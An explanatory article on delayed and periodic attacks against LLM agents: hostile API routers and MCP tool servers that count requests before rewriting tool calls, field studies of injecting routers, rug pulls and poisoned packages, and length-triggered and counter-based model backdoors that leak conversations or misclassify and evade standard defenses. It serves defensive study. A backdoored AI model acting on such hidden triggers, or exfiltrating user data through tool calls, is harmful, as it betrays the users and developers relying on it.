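# Temporally triggered attacks on LLM agents: delayed activation and periodic firing by request count

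## What is a temporally triggered attack on an LLM agent?

A temporally triggered attack on an LLM agent stays inactive for a set number of requests and then does harm, either on every later request or at intervals. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. A router is a service that carries traffic between agents and the models they use. In one case from 2026, a router forwarded 50 requests without tampering and then began to alter the commands coming back from the model, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. That article describes the measurements of routers reported in *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026).

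That router's behavior depended on how many requests it had already received, so a customer who tried it with ten or twenty would have found nothing wrong. The 51st request could trigger the attack without containing anything unusual.

### The agent loop, and who can stand inside it

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. A program calls a language model and tells it which tools it may use. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured instruction to run a tool such as a shell command or a search. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

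Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model outputs a tool call to run the test suite, and the agent runs it and returns the error message. The model then outputs calls to open a file, edit it, and rerun the tests. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer and no tool call. Even this small job produces a series of requests, where a request is one exchange between the agent and either the model or a tool. An outside party can be positioned between the agent and the model, or between the agent and a tool.

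An API router sits between the agent and the model. It checks the customer's credentials, picks an account with a model provider, forwards the request and relays the reply. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage access keys, switch between models, save money and fall back on another provider when one fails. They can adopt one by changing a single address in the agent's settings.

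Xie and colleagues explain that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second connection to the provider. The router's operator can therefore read everything that passes through, including the prompts, tool results and tool calls. The operator can also replace a tool call on its way back, and the agent has no way to tell the substitute from the original. Prompt injection, the better-known attack, uses hostile text to make a model misbehave. Here the model may have answered correctly, because the operator changes the tool call after the model answers and before the agent acts.

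A tool server sits on the other path, between the agent and the tools. It is a program, often run by a third party, that offers tools to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application that contains the model, a client inside the host maintains the connection to one server, and the server supplies the tools. The host can read the messages a server returns but not the server's memory or code, and by default it passes those messages to the model as trusted input. A hostile server can therefore return false data, omit information the agent needs, or try to extract secrets from the conversation.

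The server may be hostile from the start or become hostile later. Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider a legitimate server that an attacker takes over after the user has approved it, a malicious server posing as a useful utility, and a legitimate server whose owner adds hidden logic in an update. All three look much the same to the agent because the server works properly at first.

Routers can see more than tool servers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), summarizing the measurement study, says that a router sees every tool call and the whole context of each request, while a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server handles tool execution and can forge the output. The official MCP architecture page states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. This hampers a server waiting for a particular word from the user, but it does little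 against one that counts requests. The protocol is stateless, meaning that each request carries what is needed to interpret it, but the server can still keep its own count.

### The firing rule

Two numbers describe the timing of an attack by request count. The dormant period, D, is the number of honest requests before the first attack. The period, k, is the spacing between attacks once they have begun. Counting requests from 1, the attack acts on request t when both of these conditions hold:

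**t > D, and (t − D − 1) is divisible by k.**

With D = 50 and k = 20, requests 1 to 50 fail the first condition. Request 51 passes it, and 51 − 50 − 1 = 0, which is divisible by 20, so the attack acts. Requests 52 to 70 give 1 to 19, none of which is divisible by 20, so they go through untouched. Request 71 gives 20, so the attack acts again, and then at requests 91, 111, 131 and so on. In general, the n-th attack falls on request D + 1 + (n − 1)k.

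| Dormant period D | Period k | Requests attacked | Attacks in the first 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 51, 71, 91, … | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 51 and every one after | 50 |
| 0 | 20 | 1, 21, 41, 61, 81, … | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | all | 100 |

Delayed activation refers to D, the length of the dormant period that must end before the trigger is met. If D = 0, the attack starts on the first request. Periodic firing refers to k, and means that the attack acts on every k-th request, with honest behavior in between. If k = 1, the attack acts on every request once it has begun. If k is larger than the number of requests the agent makes after the first attack, the attack happens only once.

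The delay has a direct precedent in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' model of a server that returns the honest result while t < N and an altered one once t ≥ N, where t is the running count of calls and N is a threshold the attacker fixes. If calls are counted from 1, N equals D + 1. They state that the switch depends only on the count, not on any keyword or value in the request. Their rule has no k, so once the server starts altering results it alters every one, which matches the k = 1 row of the table with a delay added. Periodic firing by request count extends that rule to an attacker who wants to be seen less often, and for now is best treated as a hypothetical design.

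The rule also doesn't specify what t counts, which affects when the attack starts. If an agent makes 15 model calls and 3 calls to a certain tool server per task, a router with D = 50 would first act during the fourth task, while the tool server, with the same D, would first act at the end of the seventeenth. An operator could also keep one count per customer, one per session, or one for all customers. Under a shared count, a new customer might be attacked on their first request, because other customers' requests had already used up the dormant period.

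The rule also doesn't describe how serious each attack is. Rostamzadeh and colleagues catalogue a slow drift attack, in which the server alters its data a little more over many calls, so no single request separates sound answers from badly wrong ones. D still gives the point at which the falsification starts, though the damage may not be noticeable until much later.

### Counts compared with other triggers

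A trigger is the condition that must hold for an attack to act, and a request count is one kind of trigger. Matsuoka (2026) describes the general form in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* as a system that follows a malicious policy when a test T equals 1 and a benign policy when T equals 0. T may depend on the current input, the environment, the agent's memory or the software around the model. The attacker wants the harmful task to succeed when T = 1, normal usefulness when T = 0, and as few accidental activations as possible. Matsuoka distinguishes the trigger from the implant, which is the hidden rule that responds to it, and a trigger may do nothing in a system that has no implant.

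For a keyword trigger, T depends on the content of the request, so a request with the right word sets off the attack whether it is the first or the thousandth. A count trigger depends only on the number of requests, so their wording cannot make it fire sooner.

A user-profile trigger depends on who is sending the request. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into a small tool-calling model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Their triggers included a location such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a language such as French or Japanese, and a formal, bureaucratic writing style. The backdoors acted in nearly 100% of cases with the trigger and in none without it. A tester outside the trigger location could send any number of requests to such a model and see only good behaviour,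 whereas sending enough requests will eventually expose an attack that depends only on a count.

A date trigger is also temporal, but it depends on the calendar rather than the request count. Some backdoored models switch their behaviour according to the year stated in the text they read. Attacks can also use an agent's scheduled tasks. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) examines attacks in which a single injection can plant a task with a start time and a recurrence interval. The task then runs on schedule without user input, so the attack fires periodically by the clock. An agent whose owner is on holiday for a fortnight may run such an attack several times. An attack with D = 50 gets no closer to firing if the agent makes no requests in that time.

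Conversation length is easy to confuse with a request count because both grow as the agent is used. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the position of text in the model's input, so a conversation can activate one by growing long enough, without anyone adding a suspicious word. Starting a new conversation makes the input short again, but it doesn't reset a request count kept by a router's operator unless the operator counts each session separately. A very long document could also cross a length threshold in a single request, while adding only one to a request count.

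Some backdoors count something other than requests. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier backdoors into explicit triggers (a rare pattern the attacker inserts), benign triggers (ordinary words or features), combinations of several triggers, and temporal build-up. The temporal group includes a backdoor that records how often its trigger has appeared and stays inactive until a latency period has passed. Unlike a request count, which rises with every exchange, this record advances only when a user writes the trigger word.

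Attackers can combine these conditions. Crosley reports five families of trigger from the router study: tool names, content keywords, features of the user, time windows and request counts. The study's term for any attack gated in this way is conditional delivery. *MetaBackdoor* demonstrates a two-key version that requires both a piece of content and a length condition. A router might likewise attack only after its fiftieth request, and only when a command installs software. The request count then sets the earliest request on which the attack can act, but when the harm occurs also depends on the user's work.

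### The gap between planting and acting

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classifies attacks by the time between the introduction of a payload, the harmful change or instruction, and its effect. There are four classes:

- T1, instantaneous: the payload arrives and does its harm within one call to the model, as in ordinary prompt injection.
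- T2, session-persistent: the payload stays in the conversation for several turns and acts before the session ends.
- T3, cross-session cumulative: the attack writes something to the agent's long-term memory in one session and exploits it in a later one, so that no single session contains evidence of both events.
- T4, not bounded by sessions: the payload lies beneath the level of sessions altogether, or waits for an arbitrary trigger.

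Chu further divides T4 into drift and dormant forms. Drift (T4a) has no discrete payload, and behaviour worsens through long exposure to a biased environment. In the dormant form (T4b), a payload sits in the model's weights or in a supply-chain component until its trigger fires, possibly after thousands of sessions.

An attack triggered by request count fits Chu's T4b category best. A router is a supply-chain component, a count is an arbitrary trigger, and the 51st request may fall in the user's first session or the tenth. The fit is imperfect because Chu defines T4b payloads as entering during training or fine-tuning. The rule used to sort the surveyed papers also places an attack in T4 only if its payload is in the weights or training data, or if it has no discrete payload. Read strictly, that rule excludes a counter running on a third-party router.

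The other classes fit less well. If all 51 requests happen in one long session, the attack looks like T2, and Chu's remedy for T2 is monitoring within the session. But if the same requests are spread over a week, a monitor that restarts with each session cannot compare the honest behaviour with the altered behaviour. Auditing the agent's memory, the remedy for T3, would not help either, because the router's operator keeps the count outside that memory. T3 fits best only when an attacker stores the count in the agent's memory.

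### Older relatives, and attacks that only delay a reply

Temporal triggers are much older than language models. A logic bomb is code hidden in an otherwise working program that does damage when some condition holds, often a date. The AIDS Trojan of 1989, which was mailed to victims on floppy disks, counted how many times the computer had started and scrambled file names after about 90 starts. Later malware used delays to evade automated testing. Security companies run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that they watch for a limited time, and some malware does nothing until that time is likely to be over. A router with a dormant period can evade a short trial in the same way.

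A newer kind of attack also involves timing but has no dormant period. *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) describes an attacker who can delay a tool's reply by a fraction of a second but cannot otherwise alter it. Vashagh compared cryptographic hashes to confirm that every reply stayed authentic. The delays change the order in which the agent reads its evidence, which can change its decision. In one test, an agent had to choose a cloud backup provider using three pieces of evidence. Delaying the reliability report by 136 milliseconds raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol picked the attacker's preferred provider from 0% to 83.3%, with 30 runs in each condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices hardly changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash picked that provider much less often.

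The two problems need different remedies. When Vashagh had the agent wait for all three replies and read them in a fixed order, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the attacker's provider fell to 0%. Waiting for the replies and sorting them would not help against a tool server that has reached its 51st request, because the reply itself would be false.

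## How do routers and tool servers delay an attack, and has it happened?

Routers record their customers' requests so they can charge for them. In the ordinary design that Xie and colleagues describe, the router links each request to a customer's credential and records how many tokens it used. Tokens are the fragments of text by which model providers bill. Some routers also send all the requests in a conversation through the same upstream account, which is called session affinity. An operator who wants an attack to stay dormant for 50 requests can therefore use the billing records to count a customer's requests.

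Those records can be exact. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to 20 such routers, also called relays. Six let customers check their balance, and each balance fell by the cost of the reported usage, to the cent. Another relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after a request ended in a safety refusal. The researchers could not tell why, but the sequence suggests an operator's software can act on a key's history.

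An operator can count requests using only the credential attached to each one, but to change a tool call, the operator must also handle the reply as plain text. Xie and colleagues built a router that prevents this by keeping message contents inside protected hardware that the operator cannot access. The operator still sees credentials, timing and token totals, so they could count 50 requests but could not rewrite anything on the 51st.

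A tool server can count the calls made to it, but how long the count lasts depends on where the server runs. A local server is a process that the agent's host application starts and stops on the user's machine, so the count is lost when the process ends unless the server writes it to disk. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, may serve many customers, and can store the count in a database, much as a router does.

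### What the count can follow

How long a dormant period of 50 requests lasts depends on whose requests the attacker counts. Suppose a team of five developers sends its model calls through a hostile router with D = 50 and k = 1. Each developer does two tasks a day. Each task has its own session and takes 15 model calls, and five of the replies contain a shell command. Each developer also runs a local tool server, which receives three calls per task and restarts every morning. The table shows when the attack would begin if the tasks ran one after another.

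| What the count follows | First altered reply | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|
| One key that the whole team shares | Day 1, in the team's fourth task | A new key, or a new account |
| A separate key for each developer | Day 2, in each developer's fourth task | A new key, or a new account |
| Shell commands on each developer's key | Day 6, in each developer's eleventh task | A new key, or a new account |
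| One session | Never, because no session passes 15 requests | Every new session |
| All customers of the router | The team's first request, if other customers have already sent 50 | Nothing the team can do |
| One run of the local tool server | Never, because each run receives six calls | Every restart |

If the operator counts requests by key, the attack reaches heavy users first. It is also harder to detect during a trial, because a new key starts from zero. A company that opened five accounts and sent 20 requests through each would make 100 requests without any count passing 20. Replacing a key regularly would keep a customer inside the dormant period only if the operator counted by key, and an operator who bills by account can just as easily count requests across all of an account's keys.

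People who share a key also share its dormant period. A developer who joined the team on the second day would receive an altered reply to their first request, and colleagues who tried to reproduce the problem with a new key would see nothing wrong.

An attack that counts requests within each session triggers only in long jobs, which may suit an attacker because people tend to leave an agent alone during them. An attack can instead count uses of a single tool, such as shell commands. Testers who only ask the model questions would never advance that count. Counting requests across all customers hides an attack least well, because the dormant period happens only once in the life of the service and every tester who arrives later can see the attack immediately.

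Chains of routers complicate this further. Crosley repeats an example from the router study in which a developer buys access from a reseller, who buys from an aggregator, who uses the service OpenRouter to reach the company that hosts the model. The developer configures only the connection to the reseller and cannot see the rest. A hostile aggregator would presumably see the reseller's credential and not the developer's, so a count by credential would combine all of the reseller's customers, and a new customer might have no dormant period. But if the reseller spreads its traffic over ten upstream accounts, the count on each rises about a tenth as fast. The number of honest replies a customer receives can therefore differ widely from the D in the attacker's rule.

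### Does the stateless revision of MCP make a difference?

On July 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to reach most tool servers, dropped its built-in sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the session identifier and the opening handshake between client and server. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a description of the client, so any copy of a server can answer any request, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four main software development kits supported the revision by the end of its first day.

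A server that counted requests by protocol session no longer has the session's label, but it can create another. The Model Context Protocol blog notes that an application may still keep state, and recommends that a server that needs to do so issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. A hostile server could count requests by handle. This would expose it slightly more than before, because a log of the conversation would record the handle among the tool's arguments.

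The revision probably changes nothing for a server that counts requests by credential. Although each request now stands alone, a server that requires customers to log in still has to identify them, so the credential presumably comes with every request. The server can then look up the customer's total in its own database.

Many servers don't require a credential. Kale notes that MCP requires no authentication by default, and cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed on the public internet. If users don't send credentials, an operator could count requests by network address or keep one total for all users. The operator could also count by client name, but that identifies the application rather than the person, so everyone using the same application would share a count.

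The revision could also lengthen a dormant period by accident, because it lets operators run several copies of a server and send requests to each in turn. Suppose a single customer uses a server with four copies, each keeping its own count in memory with D = 50. The first copy receives requests 1, 5, 9 and so on, so its 51st is request 201. The other copies reach their 51st on the next three requests. The customer therefore gets 200 normal replies before the attack starts, instead of 50. If the copies keep a shared count in a database, the number returns to 50.

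### The 2026 study of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence that operators use delays of this kind. They bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, who rewrote an earlier summary in October 2026 to follow the paper's full text, describes four stages of testing for each router:

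1. The researchers registered an account and obtained a credential.
2. They sent a coding agent's traffic through the router while the agent worked in a sandbox on a random selection of tasks. Some tasks were their own and others came from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line problems. The work produced realistic shell commands, package installations and file edits.
3. They ran every tool call that came back, and watched the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
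4. A separate agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also planted credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and the private key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum in the traffic, then waited to see whether anyone used them.

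| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote tool calls to inject malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the rewriting behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the draining of a planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers waited for 50 requests, a real case of delayed activation by request count. The other did not count requests. It acted only when the agent seemed to be running in "YOLO mode", in which tool calls execute without the user's approval, and the project appeared to be written in Rust or Go. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary published the day after the paper, lists the approval setting and the language as separate discoveries, but by Crosley's account one router required both.

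Someone testing this second router on a Python project could have sent any number of requests without seeing the attack, while a Rust developer with approvals switched off might have encountered it in the first session.

Crosley gives the 50-request threshold (D = 50) but doesn't say whose requests the router counted. The researchers used a new account on each router, and the attack still began only after 50 requests. A total shared by all customers would probably have passed 50 before they arrived, unless the router had almost no other users. This suggests that the router counted requests by account, key, session or address, but doesn't show which. It's also unclear whether the router then altered every suitable tool call or only some of them, so k is unknown.

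These two routers illustrate two of the paper's five families of trigger, request counts and features of the user. The paper gives approval settings as its example of a user feature. The study found no router in the field that triggered on a tool name or a time window, though both triggers would be easy to build because a router already reads the tool calls and has a clock.

The study found two routers with triggers, but more of the routers tested may have had them, because the researchers could only send requests and observe the results. They warn that "a router may implement additional latent conditions that our probes did not activate." They must have sent the first router at least 51 requests to catch it. If its operator had chosen a dormant period longer than the test, the study would have counted it among the 419 routers in which it found no injection. The two routers with triggers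 may also have had further conditions that the tests never met.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) were injecting, but this rate can't be generalized to all routers. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that the researchers took a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates dominated the free set. The study did not cover company deployments or invitation-only services. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about a large, established service such as OpenRouter, which *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes as offering more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

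The paid sample is also very small. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) injected code, and even if the 28 had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%. That range is too wide to show whether paid routers are safer or more dangerous than free ones, of which 2% injected code.

Credential theft is harder to attribute than injection. A planted credential may pass through several routers, and *The Cost of Proxies* notes that a leak at any of them, or an automated scanner further along, could lead to the same misuse. The injections are better evidence of tampering because the altered command came back to the researchers' own sandbox. However, a hidden router further up the chain could have altered it, so "a router that injects" means a route on which somebody injects.

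After the delay, the attack still depends on the agent running the altered command. Liu and colleagues built a test router and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the programs checked that the reply matched what the model had produced. Rewritten commands arrived in a valid form in every case, and swapped package names did so in 99.6% of cases. As Crosley stresses, these figures measure delivery, and a permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped the command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also followed altered replies through to the agents' actions in a code repository. Without extra protection, its four coding agents had a defense success rate of 0% at every level of tampering.

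### Honest routers that turn hostile

A router's behavior can also change without a request counter. In the first of two experiments on how this happens, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 and exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had picked up the key. Whoever owns a leaked key can see traffic that customers believe is going somewhere else.

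In the second experiment, they set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, and other people then began routing traffic through them. About 2 billion tokens passed through, and 99 credentials were visible in 440 Codex sessions. A customer whose router began forwarding to such a relay would have had a long period of honest service until that day. From the outside, the change resembles the end of an attack's dormant period, although no one planned it and no particular request number triggers it.

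The decoys may also explain why only two of the nine injecting routers used a trigger. In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval. The researchers observe that an attacker would have needed no evasion against those users, because a plain rewritten command would have run. A dormant period helps an attacker mainly against people who test a service before relying on it, which many users evidently don't do.

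### A follow-up on 20 relays

In a second study of the market, published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues confirmed no injection in 3,332 replies from 20 relays. The relays offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. All had English interfaces and accepted credit cards or PayPal, so they come from a more conventional part of the market than the Taobao sellers. The researchers asked for code and setup instructions in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart. They screened the replies for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded content, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the screen flagged.

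If the replies were independent, that result puts the rate of detectable injection under this workload below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. Its relevance to delayed attacks depends on whether a relay counts requests by key or by session. In each round the researchers scheduled 185 requests per model at each relay: 135 knowledge questions and 50 requests for code or setup help. If they all used one key, a relay that counted by key with D = 50 would have left its dormant period long before the end. But every request stood alone, so a count by session would never have passed 1. The researchers also executed no tools, planted no secrets and built up no long histories, so their result is compatible with that of the earlier study, in which routers rewrote tool calls for a working agent.

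The second round did show that a relay's behavior can change between tests. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, and 24 of those came from a single relay. The second round produced no such calls. The calls named a harmless dummy tool that the researchers had declared, and a fault in translating between formats could explain them as well as tampering could.

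### Tool servers that waited for something else

The best-known delayed attacks through tool servers waited for an event, not for a number of requests. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server of their own, whose single tool offered a random fact of the day. The user approved the harmless tool. When the second server was launched again, it gave the tool a new description containing hidden instructions for the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

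This is a rug pull, a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. The client programs did not notify users that the description had changed. They asked for confirmation before sending the message, but the visible part looked innocent and the stolen text was out of view to the right. The trigger was the second launch, so the server had to keep some record of the first. The attack worked through the hostile tool's description alone, without the agent ever calling the tool, so a count of tool calls could not have served as the trigger. Invariant Labs adds that the same design could limit an attack to a short period or a chosen group of users.

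The second case involved real theft. In September 2025 someone uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and copied the name and code of Postmark's own tool. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

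The fifteen clean versions, during which Koi says developers came to trust the package, spanned only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17, and The Hacker News (2025) also dates the malicious 1.0.16 to September 17. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi estimated that some 300 organizations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by guessing how many of those copies were in use and how much mail each sent.

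The code that Snyk published has no counter. It puts the same outside address in every message, so a malicious copy leaked every email it sent, starting with the first. Exposure depended on the installed version, so a user who stayed on 1.0.15 would have been safe even after thousands of emails, while one who first installed 1.0.16 had no safe period. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines kept working.

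The third case was a flaw in a client program, the code editor Cursor. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked users to approve a tool server once and afterwards recognized it only by its name. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a server entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project. The researchers called the flaw MCPoison and reported it on July 16, 2025. Cursor released a fix on July 29, after which it asked for approval again if the entry changed at all, even by an added space. The security company Tenable says that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

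All three cases involved a change to a tool description, a package version or a configuration file that a careful user could have compared with an earlier copy. A server that counts requests needs no such change. Its code and description are the same at the 51st call as at the 50th, so Cursor's fix would have no edit to detect. PolicyLayer, a company that sells security controls for MCP, calls this a "sleeper rug pull": the server runs harmlessly for a first session or a set number of calls, until a counter or another trigger starts the harmful code. PolicyLayer describes the threat but does not report that anyone has found such a server.

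### Has anyone seen periodic firing?

Delayed activation by request count has one documented case in a real service, the 50-request router, while periodic firing has none in this evidence. Neither router study reports a service that attacked only every k-th request, and none of the three tool-server cases worked that way. PolicyLayer's description includes a threshold but no period.

The closest observed case is a relay that seemed to send some of its customers' requests to a different model. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy matched that of the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round, then fell about 25 percentage points below it in the second. The relay sometimes replied that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This is consistent with sending some requests to a model with older knowledge. The errors were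 intermittent, but nothing shows that they were periodic or that anyone meant harm. The researchers compared overall accuracy, but establishing a period would require knowing which requests in the sequence received wrong answers.

A regular period could also arise without anyone designing one. If an honest router rotated through 20 upstream services and one of them rewrote every tool call it handled, the router's only customer would see tampering on every 20th request. If other customers shared the rotation, the gaps would become irregular. An investigator who found altered replies at regular intervals would therefore have to consider a bad upstream service as well as a deliberate counter.

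Attackers may also have little reason to spread out their attacks. Xie and colleagues note that a single altered shell command can give an attacker control of a developer's machine, after which the router doesn't have to act again. Periodic firing would make more sense for ongoing theft. If postmark-mcp had copied only every 20th email, it would have collected a twentieth as much but left far fewer copies in the mail logs for someone to notice.

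## Can the delay sit in the model, its memory or the text it reads?

A router or a tool server can count requests because it is a running program with somewhere to store a number. A language model has nowhere to store one, because its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while it answers, and nothing from a request remains in the model afterwards. If the input is the same, nothing inside the model distinguishes the 51st request from the first. *Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes the usual assumption that a model has a short working context within one request and loses it afterwards, unless an outside system supplies it again.

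Chatbots and agents seem to remember because the software around them resends the earlier conversation with each new message. A model with a hidden rule could therefore respond to how long a conversation has run, but it would have no information about past sessions or others running at the same time. An attacker who wants a model to work normally for 50 requests and then attack must store the count somewhere outside the weights, or use a different trigger condition that tends to be met late.

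### Conversation length as a stand-in for a count

The backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* activate when a conversation grows long enough, so length serves as a rough substitute for a count of turns. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, process input tokens in parallel, so they need extra information about each token's position to represent word order. Training can tie a hidden behavior to this positional information.

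The researchers tested three kinds of backdoor, triggered by inputs that reach a threshold length, fall within a range of lengths, or have one exact length. In a text classification task with four small open models, all three worked on at least 96% of the inputs that met the condition. Accuracy on other inputs hardly changed.

They also checked that the backdoor was responding to position and not to some oddity in the wording. They took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers the model received. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect. The attacker's answer comes up naturally for 24.2% of inputs. Doubling the spacing between positions raised that share to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%.

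The test closest to an agent attack used ordinary multi-turn conversations with a model that could call an email tool. Once a conversation was long enough, the model was supposed to emit a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Correct leak of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
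| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The attack set in gradually. In a separate test with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model leaked its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and didn't reach 100% until 67. The researchers attribute this to the way models encode position, which makes neighboring positions look alike. Training on more examples close to the threshold sharpened the boundary but made the attack somewhat less reliable.

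Length is a worse counter than it appears from these figures, because turns differ in size. With a threshold of 700 tokens, a user whose exchanges average 70 tokens would reach it at the tenth exchange, while one who pasted in a long error message might reach it at the first. Coding agents often start with thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, so an attack with a threshold this low would have no dormant period.

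Many agents also summarize their history when it grows too long. The length would then drop below the threshold and later exceed it again, so the attack could stop and restart. This would be a rough kind of periodic firing, with intervals set by how fast the conversation grew, but the *MetaBackdoor* experiments didn't test it.

Existing defenses did poorly:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting the attack still succeeded on 90.5% of inputs, and the small improvement came from deletions that made some inputs too short to trigger it.
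- BAIT searches a model for outputs that seem tied to a hidden condition. It flagged none of the backdoored models.
- STRIP mixes extra text into an input and checks whether the model's answers become suspiciously uniform. The extra text added about 60 tokens, so STRIP worked only when this pushed the input well past the threshold.

Further training on an unrelated task cut the success rate to about 40% but didn't remove the backdoor. The researchers think the backdoor can be detected. A tester who suspected a length trigger could send similar requests at controlled lengths and watch for an abrupt change.

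### A real counter attached to a model

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built a true counter, but they had to add it to the model as separate logic. They used BERT, an older language model, to sort short texts into categories such as toxic and harmless. The added module keeps a running count of inputs that contain a combination of two rare letter strings. While the count is low, the module masks those strings and the model answers normally. Once the count is high enough, the module forces the output into the attacker's chosen category.

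The researchers set the threshold at 500 and sent 700 inputs containing the trigger. Only a few attacks succeeded before the 500th input, all of them after the 400th. From the 500th on, the success rate was between 98.7% and 100% across four datasets. When the researchers sent only 400 triggered inputs, no attack succeeded, so a test of that size would not have revealed the attack.

The design also includes a period. The module calculates an interval from the running total, O, and attacks only when O is a multiple of that interval:

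**interval = the larger of 1 and a / (c(O + 1)^b), rounded down**

The attacker chooses a, b and c. The interval, which is k in the firing rule, starts large and shrinks to 1 as O grows. When the interval is 4, the module attacks on about every fourth triggered input. Once it reaches 1, every triggered input sets off the attack. This is a published design for periodic firing, although the experiments show little of the intermediate phase beyond the few early successes.

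The equations don't reproduce the measured timing. Ding and colleagues say full activation needs a total of (a/c)^(1/b) − 1, rounded up. The values in their sensitivity tests (a = 250,000, b = 2 and c = 500) give 22, but the attacks in the main experiment began near 500. Setting c to 1 gives 499, so the 500 was probably meant as the threshold, not c. The measured curve is better evidence of the delay than the formula.

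If one request in ten contained the trigger, the module would take about 5,000 requests to reach its threshold of 500. Ding and colleagues argue that a delay would let an attacker use common words as triggers, which would make the trigger count follow ordinary use more closely. Their example is a financial chatbot that answers a routine question about a stock honestly 10,000 times and then recommends a fraudulent purchase. They didn't test this, and used rare strings in their experiments because the usual measures of success and accuracy don't work when the trigger is a common word.

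The total also returns to zero when the model is reloaded, unless the attacker arranges otherwise, so a service that restarted every night might never reach 500. The attacker must also be able to change the model's packaging or structure, since training alone won't install the module. A user who loaded only the weights into their own copy of the model's code would presumably not get the counter.

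Once the attack was active, four standard defenses lowered its success rate from 99.2% to between 96.9% and 97.9%. Removing 10% of the model's neurons made no difference. The defenses check for strange inputs or suspicious internal activity, but this attack's timing comes from added program logic. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a person might therefore find the attack by reading the model's structure. A backdoor that exists only in the weights would be much harder to find this way.

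### A date in place of a count

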